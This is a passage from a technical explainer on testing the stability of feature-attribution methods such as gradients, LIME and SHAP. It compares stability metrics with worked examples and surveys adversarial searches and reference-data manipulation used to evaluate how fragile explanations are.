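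$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

Some moves give a larger ratio than the move to (1.52, 1.00). The gradient jumps when the input crosses the line $2a = 3b$, and crossing at the nearest point, 0.0083 away, gives a ratio of about 433. If the line is within the allowed distance of the starting point, the estimate is $13 / |2a - 3b|$, which grows without limit as the starting point approaches the line. The Shapley values change gradually across the line, and their ratio never exceeds 3.2 as long as $a$ and $b$ are positive.

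The estimate therefore detects jumps well but gives little information about their size. A jump of 0.001 in an attribution would be negligible, yet an input 0.000001 away from the jump gets a ratio of 1,000. Methods that use random sampling have a similar problem. If two LIME runs on the same input typically differ by 0.05, a perturbation of size 0.001 will give a ratio of around 50 even if it has no effect. Fixing the random seed and setting a minimum perturbation size both help.

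For records made up of categories, where tiny continuous changes mean little, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare only real records. If $X$ is the set of test records, the finite-sample estimate is

$$\tilde{L}_X(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in X,\; 0 < \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert}$$

Requiring a distance above zero excludes exact duplicates. This version has been applied to about 600 test records from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. It needs no search, and because every neighbor is a real record, it avoids impossible combinations. But the result depends on which other records are in the data. If (1.52, 1.00) were the only other record nearby, the estimate for the gradient would be 161 instead of 433. An unusual applicant may have no neighbors and so no estimate. Two one-hot records that differ in a single category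 are 1.41 apart, so with a smaller radius, the test compares only people who match in every category. The formula doesn't require neighbors to have similar predictions, so the tester has to add that filter.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the denominator. Their max-sensitivity is the worst-case change, $\max_{\delta} \lVert \phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x) \rVert$, where $\delta$ can be any perturbation of length up to $r$. For the gradient in the example, this is 0 for any radius below 0.0083 and 3.61 for any larger one. The gradients of ReLU networks jump in the same way, so their Lipschitz estimates can be infinite. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions are bounded, which Yeh and colleagues give as a reason to prefer it. But it does not distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual change of the same size across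 the whole radius. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that a limit on max-sensitivity does not guarantee continuity, whereas a limit on the Lipschitz ratio ensures that attributions converge as the inputs do.

Average sensitivity, a variant that others derived from max-sensitivity, uses the mean distance instead of the largest. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, computed both on 32 datasets, with 20 random perturbations per record. The largest of 20 draws is a weak substitute for a true maximum. Their figures for feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in output, are also inconsistent. In one group of results, the method's average sensitivity never exceeded 0.862, but its max-sensitivity reached 72.6. The largest of 20 non-negative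 numbers cannot be more than 20 times their mean, so the two figures cannot describe the same draws on the same scale. Computing both measures from a single list of distances is safer.

### Comparing methods that use different scales

The ratios of 161 for the gradient and 2.2 for the Shapley values have different units, so they do not show that the gradient is 72 times less stable. A gradient is an amount of output per unit of input, while a Shapley value is an amount of output. If $a$ and $b$ are lengths in metres and the tester converts them to centimetres, the predictions stay the same but both ratios change. The gradient's ratio falls by a factor of 10,000 to 0.016, while the Shapley ratio falls by a factor of only 100 to 0.022, which makes the Shapley values look less stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their estimates unitless, but this is true only if the inputs have no units,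 for instance because the tester has standardised them.

One solution is to multiply the gradient by the input, which puts it in the same units as the Shapley values. The product goes from (0, 3.03) to (3.04, 0), a ratio of 192, and a change of units affects both methods equally. Yeh and colleagues also call plain gradients "local" and the multiplied versions "global", and compare methods only within each group. Another solution is to divide the change by the length of the original attribution, which gives 1.20 for the gradient and 0.023 for the Shapley values.

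Attributions must also have the same level of detail to be compared. Gradient methods score every pixel, while many others score whole patches. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, therefore adds up the scores within each word or image patch before comparing methods.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, deal with scale by using percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

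$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\!\left( \left\lVert \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert, \epsilon_{\min} \right)}$$

The inner fractions are computed separately for each feature, and the maximum is taken over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability. In the example, the Shapley values change by 2.7% and 2.0% and the inputs change by 1.3% and 1.0%, so the ratio is 2.0 regardless of the units.

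For the gradient, the ratio is infinite because the original attribution of $a$ was zero. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero only in the denominator. If the software replaces the zero attribution with 0.001, the ratio is about 120,000, and with 0.000001 it is about 120 million. The result then depends mainly on a constant the programmer chose.

Measuring each feature's change as a percentage of its original attribution can let the least important features dominate the score. A feature that goes from 0.001 to 0.011 has changed by 1,000%, while the main reason for a decision has changed by only 50% if it drops from 0.50 to 0.25. Attributions close to zero are common, since most models have features that hardly matter. Dividing the change by the length of the whole attribution vector avoids this problem unless every entry is close to zero.

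Agarwal and colleagues' second objection to the Lipschitz estimate is that an explanation ought to change when the model's internal processing does. In a small network they trained, some perturbed inputs kept their predicted class even though their hidden-layer activations looked like those of the other class. They therefore propose two more measures with the same numerator as RIS. Relative representation stability (RRS) divides by the percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by $|h(x) - h(x')|$, the change in the model's raw score before its conversion to a probability.

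ROS is awkward for prediction-preserving perturbations, which make its denominator small by design. If $f$ is the raw score, the Shapley values in the example have an ROS of 0.033 / 0.01 = 3.3. Moving to (1.515, 1.00) instead leaves the output at exactly 3.03 and only swaps the two Shapley values. The ROS is then 280 if $\epsilon_{\min}$ is 0.0001 and 28,000 if it is 0.000001.

RRS can fail in the opposite direction. ReLU layers output many zeros, and a unit that goes from zero to a positive value when the input changes has an infinite percentage change. This is in the denominator, so the score is zero, meaning perfect stability, however far the attribution moved. Anyone using these measures should publish the constants their software adds.

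### Ranks, top features and angles

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the features. If $R_i$ and $R_i'$ are the ranks of feature $i$ before and after the change, and there are no ties among the $d$ features, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i (R_i - R_i')^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

Kendall's rank correlation instead counts how many pairs of features keep their order. Both measures are independent of units, but they treat a near-tie the same as a clear lead. The Shapley values in the example were only 2% apart, so a trivial shift in credit was enough to produce the −1.

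With more features, the unimportant ones tend to dominate the rank correlation. Suppose a model has 20 features, of which only two matter. Swapping the ranks of those two changes the main reason for the prediction but leaves the correlation at 0.998. If noise instead shuffles the other 18 at random, the correlation falls to 0.27 on average, although nothing important has changed.

Top-$k$ overlap compares only the most important features. If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the sets of top $k$ features before and after the input change, the usual formula is $|S_k \cap T_k| / k$. Some researchers use the Jaccard index instead, $|S_k \cap T_k| / |S_k \cup T_k|$. When four of the top five features stay the same, the usual formula gives 0.8 and the Jaccard index gives 0.667, so a reader needs to know which one a study used. Tolay used the Jaccard index for the network-intrusion results.

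If the bank reports its top $k$ reasons, overlap is the measure closest to what an applicant sees, and $k$ should match the number of reasons reported. In the example, the overlap is 0 for $k = 1$ and 1 for $k = 2$. Overlap ignores order within the top $k$, and when two features are nearly tied at the cutoff, a small change in their attributions can change the score as much as a large one.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two attributions:

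$$\cos(\phi, \phi') = \frac{\sum_i \phi_i \phi_i'}{\lVert \phi \rVert \, \lVert \phi' \rVert}$$

The largest attributions determine most of the result, so noise among negligible features has little effect. But the measure ignores overall size, so an attribution that doubled in every entry would still score 1. The score can also be close to 1 when the top feature changes, as with the Shapley values here. None of these measures shows both how much credit moved and whether the features a person would read as the reasons changed, so a test needs at least a normalised distance and a top-$k$ overlap.

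### A stability score between 0 and 1

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, offer a score that is easier to read than an unlimited ratio. ERI-S, the perturbation part of their Explanation Reliability Index, adds random Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the input and converts the average distance between attributions into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ERI-S}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{E}_\delta\big[D(\phi(x), \phi(x + \delta))\big]}$$

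The tester chooses the distance $D$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise, and both affect the score. For the gradient at (1.50, 1.01) with Euclidean distance, the score is 0.58 if $\sigma$ is 0.01 but above 0.999 if $\sigma$ is 0.002, because the smaller noise almost never moves the input across the line. With cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, the score cannot fall below 0.5 unless some attributions are negative.

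The result still depends on scale after it is squeezed into a fixed range. For the single move in the table, the formula gives the Shapley values a score of 0.95 with Euclidean distance, but the score would be 0.17 if the model reported its output as a percentage instead of a proportion. Sengupta and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed much the same when they changed the distance measure, with rank correlations of at least 0.92, so the rankings may be more dependable than the scores. ERI-S can also be high when rare perturbations overturn the explanation, because it is an average.

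Sengupta and colleagues also tested a method that returns the same attribution for every input, which gets a perfect score on all the measures described so far. A linear model trained on the top features this method selected explained none of the variation in the outcome, compared with 87% for one trained on the top features selected by the gradient multiplied by the input.

Yeh and colleagues guard against this by reporting a measure of faithfulness alongside max-sensitivity. Their infidelity score checks how well the attribution predicts the effect of a substantial change $I$ to the input:

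$$\text{INFD} = \mathrm{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Let $I$ remove both features from (1.50, 1.01), taking the output from 3.03 to 0. The gradient predicts a drop of $3 \times 1.01 = 3.03$, so its infidelity is zero. An attribution of (0, 0) predicts no drop, so its infidelity is $3.03^2 = 9.18$. However, infidelity depends heavily on the choice of $I$. Saifullah and colleagues compared 17 evaluation metrics on document models, and one version of infidelity was among those they judged unreliable.

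### When random noise looks like an attack

Overlap measures are especially harsh on images, where a heat map can shift by a pixel or two without looking any different. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (AAAI 2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues found that random noise could lower scores on the common measures as much as attacks designed to change the attribution. They argue that this happens because the measures penalise harmless shifts, rather than because attributions are so fragile that random noise disrupts them as much as an attack does.

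Their remedy, called LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), counts a top pixel as preserved if it lands close to one of the original top pixels. If $N_w(S_k)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S_k$, one version of the new overlap is

$$\frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k}$$

One way to compute rank correlations is to average each pixel's attribution with those of its neighbors before ranking. A related suggestion is to choose top pixels that are spread out, by repeatedly taking the highest-scoring remaining pixel and ruling out its neighbors.

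One test randomly raised or lowered the brightness of pixels in images given to a standard classifier. For integrated gradients, the ordinary overlap was 0.26. Allowing a shift of three pixels raised it to 0.71, and also spreading out the top pixels raised it to 0.84. For plain gradients, the three figures were 0.38, 0.79 and 0.83. Much of the apparent instability therefore came from small shifts in position.

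But these higher figures need a baseline, because a large window produces matches by chance. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, allowing three pixels in each direction gives every top pixel a 7 by 7 window. A thousand well-separated pixels could then cover 49,000 of the 50,176 positions, and almost any other heat map would score close to 1. A tester can measure this effect by computing the same overlap between heat maps of unrelated images.

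Kamath and colleagues also report that 70% of survey responses agreed with their measure and 30% with the ordinary overlap. This is weak evidence. They counted a response for their measure if the participant found the two maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the map from the altered image. Only a preference for the original map counted for the ordinary overlap, so guessing evenly among the four outcomes would have given their measure 75%.

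Related columns in a table are like neighboring pixels in an image. If attribution moves from income to the loan-to-income ratio, an ordinary overlap measure counts this as a change of reason, even though an applicant might see little difference. Adding up the attributions of related columns before comparing them has a similar effect to LENS, as long as the tester chooses the groups before seeing the results.

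### Soft stability

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) measure stability without comparing two attributions. They keep the features that an explanation selects as most important, hide the rest from the model, and check whether the prediction stays the same when they reveal some of the hidden features. In one example, the patches that LIME selected were enough for the model to recognise a sea turtle, but revealing three more changed the prediction to a coral reef.

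Let $m$ be a row of ones and zeros marking the selected features, and let $x \odot m$ be the input with all other features set to zero. An explanation has hard stability at radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ features changes the predicted class. Soft stability measures how often the class stays the same. With $m'$ drawn at random from all such additions, the stability rate is

$$s_r = \Pr_{m'}\big[\text{class}(x \odot m') = \text{class}(x \odot m)\big]$$

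DebugML, a research group's blog, shows an image for which LIME and SHAP select similar-looking patches. But the stability rate for two added patches is 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP.

Checking every addition soon becomes impractical. In their image experiments, the explanation selected 49 of 196 patches, which leaves more than half a million ways to add up to three. Random sampling works much better. To estimate the rate to within $\eta$, with a probability of at most $q$ of missing by more, the tester needs

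$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/q)}{2\eta^2}$$

samples. For an accuracy of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is $\ln(40) / 0.005$, or 738 samples, however many features the input has and however many the tester adds. Halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many.

A weaker statement needs far fewer samples. If 59 random additions all leave the class unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 5% of possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but hard stability allows no exceptions, and random sampling cannot rule them out.

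Soft stability and the other measures can give opposite results. Suppose the model in the two-feature example accepts anyone whose output is above 3, and the explanation selects only the top feature. At the first point, the top feature is $b$, and the output is 3.03 with or without $a$. At the second, the top feature is $a$, and the output is 3.04 with or without $b$. The stability rate is therefore 1 at both points, although the selected feature has changed. Each explanation is sufficient for its own prediction, but an applicant whose figures changed slightly would receive a different reason.

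The definition also compares the class with the prediction for the selected features, not the full input. A selection of useless patches could score well if the model gave the same wrong answer whatever the tester added, so the tester should first check that the selected features reproduce the original prediction. The method suits images and text better than tables, where hiding features by zeroing them can create an applicant with no income and an age of zero.

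## Searching for the most damaging small change

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Adding random noise to it will almost never produce the combination of changes that most damages an attribution.

Suppose the attribution changes fastest when the input moves in one particular direction. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{d}$ with that worst direction. If the first axis points in the worst direction, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squared coordinates of that vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. For the photograph, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.0026, so a random change typically moves the input only about a quarter of one percent as far in the worst direction as a change of the same length made entirely in that direction.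 The largest cosine among a million random draws would still be only about 0.0125.

Random sampling works much better on small tables and is a reasonable first attempt there. With 20 features, the typical cosine is 0.22, and the best of a hundred draws will usually be a little over 0.5. The argument is also for an extreme case, in which one direction does nearly all the damage. If thousands of directions each do some harm, a random change will include a little of each.

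### Following the gradient of the attribution

The first well-known search for such changes came from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They take the size of each feature's attribution and divide by the total, so that $I(x)$ lists each pixel's share of the importance. The problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon, \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x)$$

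The obvious choice for $D$ is the number of pixels that drop out of the top $k$. But that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and Ghorbani and colleagues replace it with smoother scores. One version lowers the total importance of the original top $k$ pixels. Another moves the map's center of mass as far as possible, and a third raises the importance of a region that the tester chooses. The search itself goes as follows:

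1. Start from the original image, $x^0 = x$.
2. Calculate how $D$ would respond to a small change in each pixel, and move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $D$: $x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x, x^{p-1})\big)$.
3. If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit.
4. After the last step, look through all the images produced along the way and return the one with the highest $D$ among those that keep the original class.

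The search uses the predicted class only at the last step, so it can pass through images that the model classifies differently and then return to the original class. A stability test should also apply its tolerance on the prediction only at the last step.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps of size 0.5 on 512 correctly classified photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, using a small network, SqueezeNet. They attacked gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8$, out of 255 brightness levels, this random change left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods, and the searches did far more damage. In one example, the most important region moved from a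 truck to the cloud above it, while the model still recognised the truck.

The strong effect of random signs suggests that many directions of change damage the explanations in these networks. The effect is also partly due to the measure, since overlap drops with shifts of only a pixel or two. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random signs disturbed small patches of the maps without substantially altering their overall shape.

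Their argument about dimension uses a model with one nonlinear step, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, in which each gradient changes by a proportion that depends on $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose the 150,528 weights are equal and $w$ has length 1. Changing every input value by $\epsilon$ with random signs typically makes $w \cdot \delta$ about $\epsilon$ in size, while choosing signs that match the weights makes it $388\epsilon$. However, every gradient in this model changes by the same proportion, so each pixel's share of the importance stays the same. The example explains why small changes to many pixels add up, but rearranging the importance map requires a more complicated network. Curvature is the usual explanation for such rearrangements.

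Newer networks still have the problem. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) explain that they modified integrated gradients because imperceptible input changes can drastically alter its results.

### Steering an attribution towards a chosen picture

A search can also aim for a particular attribution. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took a target map $h^t$, such as the attribution for a photograph of a cat, and altered a photograph of a dog until its attribution looked like the cat's. In one case the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". They used gradient descent to minimise

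$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the attribution, $g$ is the network's full list of outputs and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered image. The first term pulls the attribution towards the target and the second holds the outputs in place, with $\gamma$ setting the balance. This is stricter than keeping the class, because it penalises any change in confidence.

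The first term is hard to minimise for networks built from ReLUs. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece. Its derivative there is zero, which gives the search no direction to move in. The function $\max(2a, 3b)$ from the previous section has the same problem, since it equals $3b + \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 3b)$. At (1.50, 1.01) its gradient is (0, 3), and very small moves don't change it at all, although it jumps to (2, 0) only 0.0083 away.

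Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU during the search with a smooth curve called softplus, as Ghorbani and colleagues had done:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The smoothed example has the gradient $(2s,\, 3 - 3s)$, where $s = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta(2a - 3b)})$. With $\beta = 10$, this is (0.85, 1.72) at the starting point. Raising $a$ or lowering $b$ increases $s$, which now gives a search a direction for reducing the importance of $b$. Two steps of 0.005 in each input lead to (1.51, 1.00), where the original function has a gradient of (2, 0). The output falls only from 3.03 to 3.02.

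A larger $\beta$ copies the ReLU more closely but makes the slope vanish again. At $\beta = 1{,}000$, $s$ is about $10^{-13}$ at the starting point and hardly responds to small changes in the input. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ gradually from 10 to 100 for most methods, which helped slightly but was not essential. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. This last step is essential because a change that works on the smoothed copy may not work on the original.

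They altered 100 random ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, taking 500 to 1,500 steps per image on the network VGG-16. The resulting attributions closely resembled their targets, while the predicted class stayed the same for every image and the median change in the network's outputs was about 0.001. Results were similar on three other networks.

The loss has no term for the size of the change, so it doesn't guarantee that the altered images stay close to the originals, although they did here. A tester with a fixed $\epsilon$ should therefore add the clipping step from the earlier search. Reaching a chosen target is also harder than causing a large change in any direction. Targeted searches therefore suit a tester who worries about deliberate deception, while someone measuring stability should leave the direction open.

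### Searches that need no gradients

Both of those searches need access to the model's internals and a differentiable explanation method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that most explanation methods can't be differentiated from end to end, and they suggest Bayesian optimisation instead. This technique fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how far the attribution would move for an untried input, and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries an input that scores well on some combination of predicted movement and uncertainty. It suits searches limited to a small number of evaluations, such as a few hundred when each explanation takes a minute to compute.

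Bayesian optimisation works poorly in thousands of dimensions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019), which is about changing predictions, avoids this by searching a much smaller space and enlarging the result to fit the image. With one value per colour for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, a change to a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 147 values instead of 150,528, but the search can find only blocky changes.

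Genetic search can handle more dimensions but needs much more computation. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts with 1,000 randomly altered copies of the image, all within the size limit. Each copy's fitness is the change in its attribution, made negative if the predicted class has changed. Fitter copies are more likely to become parents. Pairs of parents exchange half their pixels at random, some pixels then mutate within the limit, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

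Huang and colleagues compared this with random sampling on 100 images from each of three datasets, allowing both methods 500,000 samples per image. The table gives the average of the largest values they found:

| Images | Max-sensitivity: genetic | Max-sensitivity: random | Lipschitz estimate: genetic | Lipschitz estimate: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 36.1 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
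| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 328.1 | 38.5 | 314.9 | 40.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 192.2 | 11.3 | 65.6 | 3.6 |

The advantage is smallest on MNIST, which has the smallest images. This is consistent with the argument about dimension, although the networks and size limits also differed. The genetic search maximised the mean squared difference between attributions, so it increased these two quantities only indirectly.

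Huang and colleagues also estimated how rare damaging changes are. They counted a change as damaging if the class stays the same but the correlation between the two attributions falls below 0.4. The typical probability was about 1 in 200,000 for ten MNIST images and about 1 in 45 trillion for ten CelebA images. For ten CIFAR-10 images it was 45%, but in another experiment on 100 CIFAR-10 images it was about 1 in 120 million. The probability varies so much that no fixed number of random draws is enough for every image.

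A targeted search is also possible without gradients. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) uses nearly the same loss as Dombrowski and colleagues, but estimates its slope by trying random changes around the current image and checking which ones lower the loss. The attack needs only the model's outputs and the attributions, and it succeeded against several explanation methods with 50,000 queries per image. According to *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (Williams, Schrouff and Goetz, 2025), searches that alter single pixels struggle against coarser methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. Their search places semi-transparent coloured circles on the image, which leaves fewer numbers to tune.

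### The fewest words that change an explanation

Text can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so a search replaces whole words. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) fixes the amount of damage and looks for the fewest substitutions that cause it, rather than fixing the size of the change and looking for the most damage. An explanation is clearly worse if one synonym can overturn it than if seven are needed.

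The tests used LIME, which explains a prediction about text by giving each word a weight. The usual search is greedy. It ranks the words by how much the model's output changes when each one is removed, then goes down the list. For each word, it tries near neighbors in an embedding, a map that places words with similar uses close together, and keeps the replacement that makes the new explanation least similar to the old one. It stops when the similarity falls to a threshold. The predicted class must stay the same, and the search can't replace the most important words, since doing so would change the explanation trivially.

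A greedy search never goes back on a substitution, so it can use more words than necessary. Burger and Walter compared it with a small genetic search, which took roughly 250% more time per text. These are their results for patients' descriptions of symptoms, averaging 29 words, when success meant reducing the similarity to 30%:

| Similarity measure | Success: genetic | Success: greedy | Fewest words: genetic | Fewest words: greedy |
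|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted Kendall | 65% | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted Spearman | 35% | 4% | 3 | 7 |
| Spearman | 15% | 18% | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0% | 0% | none found | none found |

The genetic search usually did better here, but the choice of measure mattered more than the choice of search. LIME looks very unstable by one measure and very stable by another. The word counts are also less informative than they seem, because each is the count for the easiest text in the set. The greedy search's seven words came from a single text, since its success rate was 4%. Burger and Walter describe using twenty texts, but that number can only give multiples of 5%, not the greedy search's 4% and 18%. The two searches may therefore not have been tested on exactly the same texts.

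Another reason for caution is that substitutions can mostly reorder words that hardly mattered to begin with, as in an example from *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025). At the 30% threshold, "headaches" was still the top word, with a weight of 3.06, while the next word had a weight of 0.27.

Substitutions can change the meaning of a text or make it nonsensical. One replaced "knees" with "hips" in a description of a rash, which satisfied every constraint but changed the patient's complaint. Another turned "I have been having headaches" into "I ai been adopting headaches". Making fewer substitutions reduces the chance of such errors, but a person still has to read the result.

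### Changing the reference data behind SHAP

SHAP can also be manipulated through its reference dataset, which none of these searches change. The software uses this dataset, usually a sample of the training data, to fill in unknown features when it calculates the model's expected output. In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) alter the reference dataset but leave the explained record and the model unchanged. Their algorithm works with any model, and they tested it on tabular data from healthcare and finance. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) classifies such changes as data poisoning, separate from changes to the explained input.

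A linear model shows how little it takes. Suppose a bank's score is 0.01 times income minus 0.02 times debt, both in thousands, and an applicant earns 40 and owes 10. With a linear model and independent features, each SHAP value is the weight times the applicant's distance from the reference average:

| Average income in the reference data | Average debt | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt | Main reason against |
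|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8 | −0.05 | −0.04 | Income |
| 43 | 8 | −0.03 | −0.04 | Debt |

If the reference data contain 100 people, replacing one person who earns 250,000 with one who earns 50,000 lowers the average income by 2,000 and changes the reason the applicant receives. The applicant's score is 0.2 in both cases, so a filter on that score will never reject the change. The average score in the reference data falls from 0.29 to 0.27, so the tester should limit changes in that average instead.

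Random sampling can have the same effect. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that SHAP values and rankings for hospital data fluctuated between randomly drawn reference datasets, though less as the datasets grew. The rankings were most reliable for the most and least important variables. In the example, if incomes have a true average of 45,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, about three in ten random samples of 100 people would have an average income below 44,000. That is enough to make debt the main reason if average debt stays at 8. A search over reference data should therefore be compared with fresh random samples of the same size.

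Some changes to the reference data change the question that the explanation answers. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing these data according to the comparison that the explanation should make. "Why did I score lower than the average applicant?" and "Why did I score lower than people who got a loan?" can have different correct answers. A stability test should therefore keep the comparison group fixed and vary which of its members are in the reference data.

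### Judging the search

The largest change a search finds is only a lower bound on the largest that exists. Running the search from several random starting points inside the allowed region gives some idea of how good the bound is. If ten runs end at about the same value, more runs will probably add little, but if the best value keeps rising, the search needs more computation. Huang and colleagues found that their genetic search levelled off after about 300 rounds, and that populations above 500 made no significant difference. A random start also helps searches that use the center of mass, because the distance from the original center is zero at the original image and has no defined gradient there.

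To be a fair baseline, random noise must be given the same number of evaluations as the search and be of equal size. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has only about 58% of the length of a change that moves every pixel to the limit, so it is a weak baseline. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) build a change in a single step by blending in the most important pixels of an image from the runner-up class. They report much larger effects than Gaussian noise at equal values of the blending weight $\alpha$. But their altered images were also slightly less similar to the originals than the noisy ones, so some of the advantage may come from making a bigger change.

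When an explanation method's results vary between runs on the same input, a search that keeps the highest of 500,000 results will tend to keep one that is high by chance. Even if every input caused the same underlying change, the highest result would be nearly five standard deviations above the average. The tester should recompute the attribution of the final input several times with fresh random seeds and compare the results with repeated runs on the original input.

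The final input also needs a full check against the logical constraints, the size limit and the tolerance on the prediction, using the original model. For an image, this check should come after the pixel values are rounded to whole brightness levels and saved, because rounding can undo a finely tuned change.

A search may miss a damaging change that exists. On $\max(2a, 3b)$ without smoothing, a gradient search would stay at its starting point and report a change of zero, even right beside a jump. The same failure occurs with models made of decision trees, because their output is flat between thresholds and any slope estimated from tiny steps is zero. Only a mathematical proof covering the whole allowed region can establish that no damaging change exists. Without one, the tester can state the largest change found, the kind of search used and the number of evaluations.

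## Test results across explanation methods and groups of people

No explanation method has been the most stable in every comparison. Grad-CAM came first in a large test on photographs, while SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image, withstood attacks on medical scans better. The results differ partly because the researchers ran the tests differently.

### The first comparison, in 2018

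Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with LIME and SHAP on tabular data. They trained a random forest on each of several standard datasets, then searched within a distance of 0.1 of each test record for the nearby point that changed the attribution most. In Boston house price data, they found two almost identical records with considerably different explanations. In a separate two-feature example, both methods were stable for a linear classifier but not for a neural network.

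They then tested seven methods on a network that reads handwritten digits: LIME, SHAP, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, occlusion (covering parts of the image to see how the output changes) and layer-wise relevance propagation (passing the output score back through the network layer by layer). The search significantly changed the attributions from all seven methods, and those from LIME changed the most. LIME assigns importance to a few whole patches of the image, so a small change can add an entire patch to the explanation or remove one.

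Their best-known example is a photograph of a bull mastiff. The search changed the picture so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and the network's probability for the breed only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different. The search was too slow on large images to repeat on many photographs, so this example shows only that such changes exist.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods like LIME, which query the model with altered inputs, are less stable than gradient methods. Their search tried only 40 inputs for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the other methods, so a longer search could only have increased the measured instability of LIME and SHAP. However, some of LIME's apparent instability may come from variation between repeated runs.

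### Photographs

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compared four explanation methods on four networks and about 70,000 images. One of the methods, GradientSHAP, approximates SHAP values by sampling gradients. The researchers kept a pair of images only if both had the same predicted class. Their score averages a rank correlation, the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 values, and structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows.

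| Method | Structural similarity (ImageNet) | Rank correlation, rescaled (ImageNet) | Top-100 overlap (ImageNet) | Score: ImageNet | Score: CIFAR-10 | Score: COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
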